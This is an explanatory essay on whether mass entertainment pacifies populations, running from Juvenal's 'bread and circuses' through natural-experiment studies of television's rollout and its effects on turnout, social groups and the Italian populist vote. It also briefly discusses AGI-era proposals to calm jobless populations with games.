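# Does Mass Entertainment Reduce Political Unrest and Violence?

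## The claim that entertainment pacifies, and how it can be tested

The claim that entertainment keeps a population quiet is nearly two thousand years old. The usual version is that people with enough food and entertainment will not trouble their rulers, and that rulers know this and supply both. Mass entertainment here means content or spectacle that large audiences consume mainly for enjoyment, including television, film, games, sport and the leisure side of online platforms. For most of its history, the claim has rested on anecdote and one famous line of Latin verse.

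### Bread and circuses

The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from Juvenal's *Satire X*, a poem of the early second century AD about the foolish things people pray for, including political power. Juvenal's example is Sejanus, who ran Rome on behalf of the emperor Tiberius until a letter from Tiberius led to his downfall in AD 31. The crowd celebrates while Sejanus's statues melt in the furnace, and Juvenal remarks that the same crowd would have hailed him as emperor if his luck had held. He says the people who once granted high office and command of the legions now care only about bread and circuses. The circuses were mainly chariot races.

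The historian Devereaux (2024), in *Collections*, points out that the order of events in Juvenal's poem matters. The people lose their votes, then stop concerning themselves with public affairs, and after that hope only for food and games. Later readers, not Juvenal, added the claims that bread and games caused the people to lose their votes and that emperors used either to control them.

The history of the grain dole does not fit the bribery story well either. The list of recipients peaked at over 300,000 citizens in the 50s BC. Julius Caesar, who did more than anyone to end the Republic, cut it to 150,000, and Augustus settled it at about 200,000. Each recipient drew five modii (roughly 44 litres) of unmilled grain a month, or 60 modii a year. A household needed about 100 to 200 modii a year, so even a family on the list had to find other food and income. Devereaux thinks the Romans gave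 up their votes for peace, after six decades of civil war had exhausted them. This inference about motive is hard to check, but Caesar halved the dole while taking power, so he was not obviously using it to buy power.

In Devereaux's account, the dole averted most bread riots. The state's share was about a fifth of the city's supply, and a reserve that large discouraged the hoarding that turned a poor harvest into a famine. So there is a fair case that bread prevented one kind of disorder in Rome, but this is not evidence about the effect of the circuses.

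Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) applied the idea to an industrial future. Its rulers keep order with a pleasure drug, easy sex and the "feelies", films the audience can feel as well as see. They rarely have to use force because their subjects enjoy living this way.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, the American media critic Postman (1985) argued that television was bringing about the future Huxley had imagined. Postman wrote that tyrants had always used amusements to pacify discontent, but still needed censors because their subjects could tell serious talk from a show. He argued that once politics itself takes the form of a show, censorship becomes unnecessary.

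### Four outcomes

These writers are not predicting the same thing. Huxley's citizens love the system they live under. Postman's Americans can no longer follow a serious argument. Juvenal's Romans have no votes to cast and cheer for whoever wins. "Pacify" is a loose word, and at least four separate outcomes shelter under it:

- Individual violence: the assaults, robberies and killings that people commit for private reasons.
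- Civic participation: taking part in public life by ordinary means, such as voting, attending meetings and joining associations.
- Support for a regime: what people think of the government they live under, which researchers usually learn from surveys.
- Political unrest: collective action against those in power outside normal procedure, which includes protests, riots, strikes with political aims and rebellion.

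A fall in voting, unrest or individual violence need not mean a fall in the others. Someone who stops voting may still riot, and may even be more likely to because they no longer expect voting to change anything. But voting and unrest can also fall together. Trade unions encourage both voting and striking, so a country whose unions weaken may see less of both. Individual violence is even less closely linked to revolt, since most fights have no political aim and a crowd of a hundred thousand can bring down a government peacefully.

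Approval of a regime is perhaps the easiest of the four to mistake for calm. A survey measures a population's average opinion, but a determined minority is enough for a revolt. People also obey governments they despise, because they fear the police or doubt that anyone else will join them. In East Germany, for example, Kern and Hainmueller's *Opium for the Masses* (2009) found that West German television made people more satisfied with their lives and more supportive of the communist regime, yet mass protests still brought that regime down in 1989. *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), from The Monkey Cage, summarised a later article by Kern, which found that the broadcasts did not set off the protests either. If both findings are right, the programmes raised support for the government but had little to do with its fall.

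### How entertainment might act on them

The simplest way entertainment can reduce crime is by occupying possible offenders. Dahl and DellaVigna (2008), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, call this voluntary incapacitation. Prison incapacitates offenders by force, whereas here they choose to spend their time on entertainment. A young man who would otherwise have spent Friday night drinking in a car park, and perhaps fighting there, is watching a film. The effect can last a little beyond the end of the film because people who spend the evening at the cinema also drink less. This mechanism has no obvious bearing on whether anyone resents the government.

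Information displacement, the loss of political knowledge when entertainment takes time away from news, works more slowly. For example, a woman who starts watching a quiz show over dinner instead of reading the local paper may be unable to name the candidates for mayor by the next election. This loss of knowledge probably reduces civic participation. Its effect on unrest is less clear, because a person who misses the news misses both the scandal that might have angered her and the government's explanation of it.

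Huxley's mechanism is the escapism effect, in which entertainment makes life under a government easier to bear and so makes people more content with it. A clerk who comes home from a dull job past half-empty shops, for example, watches a favourite serial and complains a little less about the government. The direct effect is on support for the regime. Escapism could also reduce unrest, but only if discontent would otherwise have led people like the clerk to revolt.

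Entertainment may also provoke violence through imitation or arousal, as when two boys leave a boxing film worked up and shove a stranger at the bus stop. Laboratory experiments in psychology find that violent media raise aggression in the short run, yet Dahl and DellaVigna found that violent crime in the United States fell on days when more people went to see violent films. These results are compatible because in a typical experiment the comparison group watches something milder in the same laboratory. The violent film doesn't keep anyone from a night at the bar, so only arousal can make a difference. Outside the laboratory, arousal operates alongside voluntary incapacitation, which means that people who choose to see a film are kept away from riskier places. Dahl and DellaVigna also saw indirect signs of arousal, but the effect of voluntary incapacitation was larger.

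Entertainment can also help people organise by bringing them together. Football supporters who already know one another and share chants can join a demonstration as a group, and players who meet every night in a game's chat channel can use it to agree on when and where to gather. The racing crowds of Constantinople did something similar in the Nika riots of 532. Such ties seem to matter a good deal in revolts. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied the East German uprising of June 1953 and concluded that social ties probably played an important part in its rapid spread. If so, the form of entertainment may matter as much as its content, because stadiums bring strangers together while television mostly keeps people at home.

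The "bread" half of the claim has a separate mechanism, opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by fighting, rioting or committing a crime, such as wages or a benefit. For example, a warehouse worker stays away from a riot because he would lose his job if arrested. A payment works this way only if rioters stand to lose it. An unconditional payment may still calm people by removing the hardship that angered them. The Roman dole seems to have worked mainly in this second way, by keeping grain affordable so that people had less reason to storm the granary.

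Any entertainment works through several of these channels at once, some of them in opposite directions. A study that counts assaults or protests will normally measure their combined effect over the period it covers. Crime figures for a single weekend can capture nearly all of the voluntary incapacitation but miss information displacement.

### Why comparing viewers with non-viewers misleads

The obvious test, comparing how often heavy and light television viewers protest, can mislead because people choose how much to watch. Heavy viewers may be older, in poorer health or more often alone than light viewers, and such people would probably attend fewer demonstrations even without television. Causation can also run the other way. A man who has lost faith in politics may stop going to meetings and watch game shows instead, and a survey would then record him as a heavy viewer who takes no part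 in public life.

Statistical adjustment for age, income and health corrects only for measured differences, and data sets rarely include temperament or disillusionment. Kern and Hainmueller gave this self-selection as one reason for the lack of reliable evidence on how foreign broadcasts affect authoritarian rule. East Germans who already disliked the regime had good reason to watch Western television, so a simple comparison of viewers and non-viewers could easily have made it look as if the broadcasts turned people against the regime.

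Comparing people who watch violent films with people who don't can be badly misleading. Dahl and DellaVigna conclude that violent people are drawn to violent films, so a researcher would expect to find more violence among the audience and might well blame the film. Comparing days instead of people shows less violence when violent films draw large audiences, because the films keep the most violent part of the population off the street for the evening.

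### A town behind a mountain

Researchers address this problem by looking for differences in exposure that viewers did not choose. In a hypothetical country that has never had television, two market towns have the same size, trades and politics. In an average year, 10 of every 100 adults in each town join a protest. The national broadcaster then builds a transmitter on the coast. One town receives the signal, but a mountain blocks it from reaching the other.

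In a natural experiment, chance, geography or an unrelated decision exposes some people to something and not others, so that the two groups can be compared. Suppose one town is open to a broadcast signal and another is hidden from it, and in both towns 10 adults in 100 join a protest. Five years later, the figure is 6 in the open town and 9 in the hidden one. The hidden town's drop of 1 per 100 may be due to good harvests, and the open town would presumably have had the same drop without the signal. The signal therefore accounts for 3 of the open town's drop of 4 per 100.

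Having a signal is not the same as watching, however. Say that 70 of every 100 adults in the open town watch regularly, and that 10 of every 100 in the hidden town do so too, on visits to relatives across the valley. The mountain can then serve as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes exposure but affects the outcome in no other way. The calculation divides the difference in protest by the difference in viewing:

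effect of watching = −3 ÷ (70 − 10) = −0.05

For every 100 people who watch because the signal reached them, there are 5 fewer protesters. This figure doesn't apply to people who would have found a way to watch anyway, or to people who would never have bought a set.

The comparison isolates the effect of television only if the mountain affected unrest in no other way. If it also kept out the railway, newspapers and union organisers, the calculation would wrongly attribute their effects to television. Researchers can check whether the two towns had similar trends in unrest before the transmitter was built, and whether the hidden town is poorer or more remote, but they cannot prove that the mountain had no other effect on unrest. Because the transmitter carries news as well as comedies, the estimate is for television as a whole, not entertainment alone, unless the programmes were nearly all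 of one kind.

In a randomised trial, researchers create the difference in access to entertainment themselves. They might draw lots among the households behind the mountain and give the winners a satellite dish. With enough households, winners and losers will be alike on average in every trait, including those nobody measured. This makes a trial the most trustworthy design where one is possible. Trials are better for studying votes and opinions than for studying riots. Neighbours without a dish come round to watch, which blurs the comparison. Riots also involve crowds, so researchers would have to draw lots among whole towns. They would need a great many towns, because most go for years without a riot.

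### Why the question has come back

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. Other definitions exist. OpenAI's, quoted in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with the mental abilities of a well-educated person and makes no prediction about jobs. An economic definition suits a question about bread, but it covers what AI is able to do, which may differ from what employers use it for. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), some forecasters set the threshold at more than ninety percent of the economic roles that existed in 2025, and they count what AI could feasibly do, whether or not employers have adopted it. AGI in this sense could exist for some time while most people still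 went to work.

If the jobs did disappear, several of the channels would shift together. People would have far more hours to fill, no wages to lose by rioting, and no labour to withdraw in a strike. Some technologists have already proposed a version of Rome's bread and circuses. Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* profile as reporting that Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, argued before he left OpenAI in 2020 that immersive video games could ease the unrest joblessness would bring. Wilkins adds that it is uncertain whether Amodei still thinks so. Miessler (2025), in *The Government Solution to AI Inequality Might Be UBI + Really Good Games*, suggests combining games with a basic income.

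Such schemes rest on the assumption that somebody would still need to keep the public content. The economist Carvalho (2025) describes an unlikely but very bad case in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Elites, the small groups that control the state, its armed forces or most productive capital, have until now depended on the consent of citizens, who cooperate or acquiesce by voting, paying taxes, working, serving in the military or not revolting. It is not clear that the owners of an automated economy would have to worry about a hungry capital city, as an emperor did.

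## Television's arrival and civic participation in the United States, Norway and Indonesia

Television reached most countries one transmitter at a time, and for years a household's access depended on terrain, distance from a transmitter and how quickly officials licensed stations. Researchers have used these rollouts mainly to study civic participation, because governments publish turnout by district, while comparable local counts of protests in the 1950s are much harder to find.

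### The American rollout

*Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) starts from the steep fall in American turnout after 1960. The fall was puzzling because Americans were growing richer and better educated, which usually goes with more voting, and many legal barriers to registration were disappearing. By the 1980s and 1990s, average turnout in presidential elections was lower than in any decade since the 1920s. Television spread just before and during this decline. By 1960, 87 percent of households had a set, and they watched it for about five and a half hours a day. Early enthusiasts had expected television to make Americans better citizens, and one foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process".

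A national coincidence of this kind is weak evidence, because much else changed in those decades. Gentzkow instead compared counties, some of which got television more than ten years before others. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, licensed commercial television from July 1941. Less than a year later, to save materials for the war, the government banned the construction of new stations. The FCC issued over 100 licences between 1946 and 1948, then stopped in September 1948 because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with one another. It spent several years reallocating frequencies and resumed licensing in April 1952. A city that won its licence in the summer of 1948 could therefore have television years before a similar city that applied that autumn.

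The two interruptions divided the counties into three groups. Television came to 83 counties before 1945, to 1,052 between 1945 and 1951, and to 1,823 in 1952 or later. Broadcasters went first to the largest and richest markets, and population and income together explain 69 percent of the variation in when a market got its first station. The war and the freeze widened the gaps between early and late markets but did little to change their order.

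A fair comparison is still possible because television signals reached far beyond the big cities. Stations broadcast over a radius of roughly 100 miles, which took in farming counties that no broadcaster would have built a station for. The Chicago market included Cook County, which was 99 percent urban and had 4,726 people per square mile, and Newton County, Indiana, which had no urban population and 27 people per square mile. Newton County can be compared with equally rural counties that happened to be too far from a big city to get an early signal.

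The calculation uses turnout in congressional races, as a share of everyone legally entitled to vote, in about 3,000 counties from 1940 to 1970. In simplified form it is:

turnout = county effect + region-and-year effect + β × years of television + controls + error

The county effect controls for permanent differences between counties, such as a tradition of high turnout. The region-and-year effect controls for anything that moved turnout across a whole region in a given year, such as an exciting presidential race. "Years of television" is zero until the first station goes on air and then rises by one every year, so β is the change in turnout, in percentage points, for each additional year of television. A gradual effect is more plausible than a single drop because families bought sets over several years and political knowledge takes time to fade.

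The controls include the closeness of the race and the county's population, income, education, age, racial make-up and density. Gentzkow also let the path of turnout over time vary with a county's population, income and pre-war turnout. Otherwise, a social change that began in big cities in the 1940s and spread outwards could have looked like an effect of television.

These precautions reduce the estimated fall in turnout from 0.42 to 0.14 percentage points for each year of television, so about two thirds of the apparent effect came from differences between counties that got television early and those that got it late. The remaining effect is too large to put down to chance.

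The fall in turnout is concentrated in off-year elections, the congressional elections held midway between presidential ones. Off-year turnout fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year of television, or 2 points per decade. A county whose first station opened in 1950 would have had turnout about 1.6 points lower in 1958 than without television. In presidential years the estimated fall is about a third as large, at 0.7 points per decade, and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5 points per decade to a very slight rise.

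Several checks support the view that television caused the fall in turnout. From 1946, turnout in the early counties fell relative to the late ones, and the gap largely stopped widening once the late counties had television too. When Gentzkow split the counties into thirds by each of population, density, urbanisation, income, schooling and pre-war turnout, television lowered turnout in all eighteen groups, although the fall in the poorest third could have been due to chance. The effect was as strong in sparsely settled counties as in dense ones, but it should have been weaker there if some upheaval specific to big cities had caused the decline.

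The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Outside the South, off-year turnout fell by 11 points between the 1950s and the last two decades of the century; in the South, the return of Black voters to the polls muted the decline. In Gentzkow's preferred calculation for the non-South, television had lowered off-year turnout by 5.6 points by 1970, about half the decline. For presidential years, the figure is 3.1 points out of 13, or about a quarter. Other reasonable versions of the calculation give 4.1 to 9.5 points for off-years, or from under two fifths to nearly nine tenths of the decline, and 1.3 to 6.2 points for presidential years.

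### What Americans stopped reading and hearing

People who watch television for four or five hours a day still have time to vote every two years, so if television reduced turnout, it probably did so by changing what they knew or cared about. Gentzkow's explanation is information displacement. Television made entertainment much cheaper and better but added only a little political news, and its viewers gave up media that had carried more.

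Early television carried little news. Until 1963, the evening bulletins on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes. Local stations usually scheduled half an hour of news, including twenty minutes of sport and weather. Network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television in 1950 and 1955. But the average household cut its radio listening from four hours a day to just over two between those years, and newspaper circulation fell in the states that got television early relative to states that got it late.

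A national survey of about 1,900 citizens took place at the 1952 election, at the end of the licensing freeze, when access to television depended more on luck than at any other time. After adjustment for income, education and other traits, people in counties with television were 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. In the whole sample, 79 percent had read about it in a newspaper and 70 percent had heard about it on the radio.

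Interviewers also asked people whom they planned to vote for and, after the election, whom they had voted for. Respondents who could name a real candidate counted as informed. Before the election, intending voters in television counties were 25 points less likely to name a candidate for the House of Representatives, with no clear difference for the Senate or governor. After the election, the gap was 34 points for the House and 24 for the Senate. The 11-point gap for governor could have been chance. The larger loss for the House fits the information displacement theory, which predicts it because a television station covering a whole city and its surroundings has little time for any one House district.

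These survey results are weaker evidence than the turnout results. They come from a single election, so they cannot show whether people in television counties knew less than before it arrived. They are also imprecise, since the margin of error around the 25-point gap runs from about 2 points to 47. A later event in Pittsburgh is consistent with them, however. When a strike closed the city's newspapers for eight months in 1992, residents, who still had television, knew less about their House race than people in a similar county nearby, but just as much about the presidential race.

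Television may have lowered off-year turnout by leaving people less informed about candidates, or by making politics seem less interesting, which could have hurt off-year elections first because people cared about them least. Gentzkow has a test that helps distinguish these explanations. The more House districts a television market contained, the less attention a station could give to each. If ignorance of candidates kept people from voting, off-year turnout should fall most in the markets with the most districts, while the number of districts should not affect presidential turnout. Both predictions held, and about six additional districts made the off-year effect 18 percent larger. A general loss of interest in politics would not obviously produce this pattern. But the same survey showed no sign that people in markets with more districts knew less about their candidates, so it does not support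 that step of the explanation.

Prior's *The Incumbent in the Living Room* finds that less-educated Americans in districts with television stations knew more about their sitting member of Congress and were more likely to vote for that member, which seems to contradict the displacement story. For people who had never followed politics in print, television was an easier source of news. Sitting members got favourable coverage throughout their terms, while challengers were less newsworthy and had less money. Television could therefore have taught some people their member's name while leaving the public as a whole with less information for choosing between candidates. The average loss of knowledge in the 1952 survey may also hide gains among people who knew least to begin with.

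### Norway and Canada

If information displacement explains the American result, television with more political content should reduce turnout less, or even raise it. Norway is a good place to test this. When its parliament debated television, opponents warned of "American conditions", and the country settled on a public monopoly modelled on the BBC. Broadcasts began in 1960, but mountains and scattered settlements meant signals took more than two decades to reach everyone.

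Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, combined the dates at which signals reached each municipality with four decades of local turnout figures. Television raised turnout by a modest amount, but too consistently to be chance. Sørensen also had surveys that followed the same people through three successive national elections, so he could see how their habits changed when a signal arrived. The American survey of 1952 could not show such changes because it covered only one election. Television quickly became a major source of political information and made people more interested in politics.

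BI Norwegian Business School's *How public broadcasters influence voting behaviour* (2017) explains that television replaced radio as a source of political news in Norway but did not reduce newspaper subscriptions, and that local newspapers were the main source of information on local politics. This may help to explain why turnout rose by about as much in local council elections as in national ones, although television gave local affairs little coverage. People who had become more interested in politics through television could still read about the council in the paper.

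A second Norwegian rollout makes it unlikely that Norwegians, or small countries generally, simply respond to television differently from Americans. Norway liberalised broadcasting in 1981, and commercial cable television then spread unevenly. Ellingsen and Hernæs (2018), in *The Impact of Commercial Television on Turnout and Public Policy*, found that turnout in municipal elections fell where more households had cable, and that cable reduced people's exposure to political information in the mass media. Public television had raised turnout in the same country a couple of decades earlier. The comparison isn't perfect, because cable arrived in homes that already had a television and let viewers who were bored by the news switch to another channel.

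Canada allows a tighter comparison because two kinds of television arrived there at the same time. Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, studied the first years of Canadian television, 1952 to 1958, when the government allowed only one station in any area. Some places got a station owned by the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), the public broadcaster, and others got a private station. Private stations also carried the CBC's national programmes, but filled much of the remaining time with American entertainment and with local news, which was popular and cheap to make. In prime time, private stations showed about 40 minutes of locally produced information for every hour of nationally produced information, compared with 18 minutes on public stations.

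The data cover 263 electoral districts and seven general elections between 1935 and 1958. As in the United States, stations came early to the most populous places, so districts near Toronto and Montreal were bound to get a signal sooner than remote ones. To account for this, Bühler and Dickens simulated 500 alternative versions of the network, in which the stations opened in a different but plausible order, and calculated the average signal each district would have received. They then estimated the effect of having a stronger or weaker signal than this average. The estimate therefore depends less on places like the suburbs of Toronto, which would have had early television in nearly every version, than on distant districts that got television sooner than their location would suggest.

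Television lowered turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points overall, but the entire drop came from districts with public stations. It had no statistically significant effect on turnout in districts with private stations. *National Content, Local Consequences*, 190researchblog's summary of the version that the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2026, reports a drop of 2.1 points in public-station districts and again none in private-station districts. In Canada, 8 to 12 percent of district races in this period were close enough for a change of 2 to 3 points to matter.

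Entertainment cannot explain the difference in turnout between districts with private stations and those with public ones, because in 1956 private stations devoted slightly more of their airtime to it. Newspaper circulation fell at much the same rate in cities with either kind of station, but only the private stations replaced the local news that people had stopped reading. The government did not assign station types at random, and the CBC took Toronto and Montreal for itself, so some other difference between the districts may have contributed. But turnout in the two kinds of district had moved in parallel before television, which makes this less likely.

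Members of parliament seem to have noticed, because in the published version those from public-station districts spoke less about their own areas and voted with their parties more reliably than those from private-station districts. The evidence on re-election is less consistent. In 2024, Bühler and Dickens found no advantage for sitting members, but in the published version the value of incumbency rose by about 11 percent where television was public. The turnout result hardly changed between the two versions, so it deserves more confidence.

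Turnout fell in some places after television arrived but not in others, which counts against the idea that television quietens citizens simply by amusing them. It fell in the United States, where television carried little political news and drew people away from newspapers and radio. It rose slightly in Norway, where television covered politics seriously and people kept reading newspapers. In Canada, turnout fell where viewers lost local news and held steady where the television station provided it.

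Public ownership of television had no consistent effect on turnout. Public television raised turnout in Norway and lowered it in Canada, although both services concentrated on national affairs. The most likely reason is that Norwegians added national television news to a local paper, while many Canadians replaced their local paper with it.

American radio fits this pattern too. As Gentzkow notes, earlier research found that the spread of radio in the 1930s increased turnout in elections for governor. It carried more politics than early television, people could listen while they read, and newspaper circulation did not drop when radio arrived.

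None of this completely rules out entertainment as a cause of lower participation. The private Canadian stations broadcast a lot of entertainment along with local news, and the two could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. In the United States, people gave up newspapers largely because television was more enjoyable, so entertainment probably drew them away even if the loss of information lowered turnout. The early years of Italian commercial television are useful because it carried almost no news, which helps separate the effect of entertainment from that of news.

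### Villages in Java

Civic participation includes belonging to organised social groups as well as voting. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the American political scientist Robert Putnam described the decline of such groups in the United States and argued that television had played a major role. He thought the groups mattered for more than the pleasure of belonging, and had argued in an earlier book on Italy that places with weak social ties are worse governed. Social scientists call these ties, and the trust that goes with them, social capital.

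The causal evidence for television's role was thin, as Putnam acknowledged, and rested on a single study of three isolated Canadian communities in the 1970s. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) tested Putnam's argument in rural Indonesia, where Olken could measure both community groups and the quality of local government.

Olken surveyed about 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. The average village had 179 social groups, or one for every 15 adults, including Koran study circles, neighbourhood associations, women's groups and savings clubs. Seventy percent of homes had a television, but the number of channels a village could receive varied. Transmitters stood near the large cities, and a mountain between a village and the city could block several channels that came in clearly a few miles away.

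Mountain villages may differ from villages on the plain in other ways, so Olken compared villages within the same district and adjusted for elevation and distance to towns. He then checked whether villages with more channels had already differed before private television arrived. Of 24 characteristics, three were related to the number of channels, including whether the village had a social welfare group in 1990, which was worrying. The relationships disappeared when he removed the two subdistricts, out of 155, with the most extreme reception. He used the remaining 153 for his main results and found similar results with all 155.

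Each additional channel led people to watch about seven more minutes of television a day. People with an additional channel also listened to seven more minutes of radio, because places with a good television signal tend to have a good radio signal. The estimates therefore measure the combined effect of 14 more minutes of television and radio a day, an increase of about 8 percent.

With each additional channel, a village had about 7 percent fewer groups, or about 12 fewer in the average village. According to village informants, attendance at group meetings fell by about 11 percent per adult. The declines were smaller when Olken asked villagers about their own activities. They took part in 4 percent fewer types of group and went to about one fewer meeting in three months, from an average of 23. The estimate for meetings is too imprecise to rule out no change.

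The losses were greatest among groups that help run the village, such as neighbourhood associations, school committees and volunteer teams that repair paths and drains. The number of savings clubs, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns drawing it out, fell by about 14 percent with each additional channel. Religious groups showed no clear decline. People did not make up for the lost meetings by visiting one another at home, and if anything they visited less.

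Lack of time seems a poor explanation for these changes. Fourteen extra minutes of viewing and listening a day add up to about 21 hours over three months, but villagers each attended only about one fewer meeting in that period. Most of the extra time must have replaced something other than meetings or overlapped with other activities, as radio listening often does. The change in trust also suggests that television altered attitudes. On average, 25 percent of villagers said that people in general could be trusted, and each additional channel lowered that figure by 3.6 percentage points. Trust in immediate neighbours hardly changed.

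Trust in leaders also fell. Each additional channel reduced the share of villagers who said they could trust the government by 3.6 percentage points, the president by 3.3 and the village head by 4. Villagers were asked whether they could trust these people or had to be careful in dealing with them, which is not the same as asking whether they approved of a regime. Still, trust would probably not have fallen if entertainment had made villagers more content with their rulers. The additional channels also carried national news, which may have made people warier in a country that had emerged from authoritarian rule only in 1998.

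Olken also compared subdistricts across Indonesia before and after private television spread from 1993. Each new channel reduced the share of people who took part in any social organisation by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 54 percent. When he used only the differences in signal that mountains caused, the fall was 8 points. The Java survey found an effect in the same direction, but religious groups accounted for much of the decline nationally and almost none of it in Java. A cruder official measure of reception, applied to the Java villages, showed no effect on viewing or the number of groups. Olken attributes this to the official survey recording only whether a village could receive a channel, and not whether the picture was clear enough to watch, as his did.

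### Why the roads did not suffer

All the villages in the Java survey were about to build a road of one to three kilometres with money from a government programme financed by the World Bank. Villagers planned the road at an open meeting, and the people in charge had to account for the money at three more. The programme gave Olken an unusually direct test of Putnam's claim that weak societies are badly governed. If that claim was right and television weakened village society, villages with more channels should have lost more of the money to theft.

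His team sat in on the meetings and recorded who came, who spoke and what they discussed. When the roads were finished, engineers estimated what each one had cost by digging out samples to see how much material the builders had used, checking prices with local suppliers and asking workers what they had earned. He measured missing money as the difference between this estimate and the village's official accounts. On average, the villages reported spending about a quarter more than the engineers estimated.

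Attendance at the meetings fell by about 3 percent with each additional channel, but the same number of people spoke, and they were no less likely to raise a problem involving corruption or to take serious action over one. The amount of money that went missing did not increase either. The main estimates point to slightly less theft where there were more channels, but this result depends on which villages are in the sample.

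The details of the meetings suggest why. A typical meeting drew about 40 people, of whom about eight spoke, so a 3 percent fall meant about one fewer person, probably someone who would not have spoken. Corruption came up at only 6 percent of the accountability meetings, and only 2 percent led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or requesting an outside audit. Meetings that rarely addressed theft could lose some attendees without much effect. Olken also ran an experiment that raised attendance at the same meetings in some villages by distributing extra invitations, and this had no significant effect on the missing money either.

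Olken's findings in Java supported the first half of Putnam's argument but not the second. Television reduced participation in groups, but this did no visible harm to the one public project that Olken could inspect. Outside funding and compulsory accounts gave that project, a road, a fair amount of protection. The decline of the volunteer repair teams might have done more harm to paths and drains that no ministry was paying for. Olken could not test the effect on voting, because 99 percent of the villagers said they had voted in the last parliamentary election.

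### From television to broadband, and from voting to protest

Gentzkow suspected that cable, video games and the internet would push politics further out of people's leisure time. Like television, broadband brought far more entertainment into the home, but it also brought news on demand and a means of organising. The results are correspondingly mixed. In their review, Bühler and Dickens cite Falck and colleagues (2014) and Gavazza and colleagues (2019) as showing that the internet reduced political engagement. They place Campante and colleagues (2018) and Donati (2023) among studies whose findings vary with the setting. They also cite several studies, including Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in which digital technology helped bring people out to protest.

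The television studies are not evidence about unrest, because none of them measured protests, riots or violent crime. Gentzkow, Sørensen, Bühler and Dickens measured voting, while Olken measured groups, meetings and missing money. In the United States, nearly nine out of ten homes had television by 1960, and the following decade brought mass demonstrations and some of the worst urban riots in the country's history. This sequence doesn't show whether there would have been more or less unrest without television, but it does show that widespread television viewing and lower turnout can coincide with serious unrest.

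The Indonesian findings could mean that television made unrest either less or more likely. Neighbourhood associations and savings clubs bring together people who might later protest together, so a village with fewer of them may find it harder to organise. But its inhabitants also trust the government less, and so may have more reason to protest. Indonesia had several violent conflicts in the years Olken studied, which might have shown which effect was stronger. He had to leave the provinces concerned (Aceh, Maluku, East Timor and Irian Jaya) out of his national comparison because the government's surveys there were too unreliable.

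## Entertainment-only television in Italy and the populist vote

In the 1980s the businessman Silvio Berlusconi, who later became prime minister, built the network that dominated Italian commercial television. It had no newscasts until 1991, by which time nearly every Italian could receive it. Towns that got the network early therefore had several more years of its entertainment than other towns, but no more of its news.

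### A network without news

Italian law banned private television until 1976 and then allowed it only at local level. Business groups got round the restriction by having nominally independent local stations show the same programmes at the same time. Berlusconi launched one such network, Canale 5, in 1980 and bought two rivals, Italia 1 and Rete 4, between 1982 and 1984. The company that owned all three later became Mediaset. The Constitutional Court had ruled this kind of simultaneous broadcasting illegal in 1981, and in October 1984 judges in Turin, Rome and Pescara ordered the networks' transmitters confiscated. The government of Bettino Craxi, the Socialist leader and Berlusconi's long-term political sponsor, rescued the networks with an emergency decree that parliament later made law.

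In 1985 Mediaset's 1,710 transmitters gave about half the population a good signal. Once its legal position was secure, it expanded to reach 87 percent of Italians in 1987 and 98 percent by the end of 1990.

Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared how towns with and without early access to Mediaset voted over the next three decades. They classified the programmes in newspaper listings for the first week of every month from 1983 to 1987. Mediaset gave 63 percent of its airtime to light entertainment and 27 percent to films, with almost no news or educational programmes. The state broadcaster, RAI, gave 34 percent to news and 22 percent to education. In an interview for Good Authority's *Junk television promoted populist politics long before Fox News and Trump*, Tesei recalled that Mediaset showed quiz shows, sport and American serials such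 as *Dallas* and *Dynasty*.

RAI already reached almost the whole country, so a family with Mediaset could still watch the evening news. The Italian evidence is therefore about adding a lot of entertainment to existing television, whereas Gentzkow studied the arrival of television itself.

### Comparing towns in the same area

Berlusconi probably did not place his early transmitters to win votes. Most came with the local stations he bought, and he did not announce his party, Forza Italia, until December 1993, three months before its first election. But those stations tended to be in larger and richer places, which might have voted differently even without his television.

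To deal with this, Durante and colleagues adapted the method Olken had used in Java. For every pair of transmitter and municipality, they used software to estimate how much signal would be lost to distance and hills. They subtracted this loss from the transmitter's power to get the signal that reached the town, and assigned each of Italy's 8,100 municipalities the value of its strongest signal. They then repeated the calculation for an imaginary Italy without mountains. This second value depends on how near a town is to powerful transmitters, and so partly on how near it is to a big city. If two towns have the same value without mountains but different values with them, the difference comes from the terrain between the towns and the transmitters.

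In simplified form, the calculation is:

vote share = β × actual signal + γ × signal without mountains + local area effects + controls + error

The local area effects limit the comparison to towns in the same electoral district and the same local labour market, an area within which people commute to work. The controls include altitude, ruggedness, income and education. β is the change in a party's vote share, in percentage points, when the signal is one standard deviation stronger. The standard deviation measures how much the signal typically varies between towns, and here it is about 124 decibels. In Olken's Indonesian data, a rise of about 100 decibels could take a town from no picture to a clear one.

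Without controls, a stronger signal is associated with 2.9 extra points for Forza Italia in 1994. Comparing only nearby towns and adding the full controls reduces this to 0.85 points, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 1.3.

Several checks suggest that this remaining effect is real. Signal strength in 1985 was not clearly related to how towns had voted in 1976, 1979 or 1983. The estimate is almost the same, at 0.88 points, in towns with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants. Stations were expanding to reach bigger places, so whether these small towns got a signal was most likely due to chance. Durante and colleagues also paired neighbouring towns that would have had similar signals on flat land, but only one town in each pair had good reception. These pairs give estimates of 0.58 to 0.83 points.

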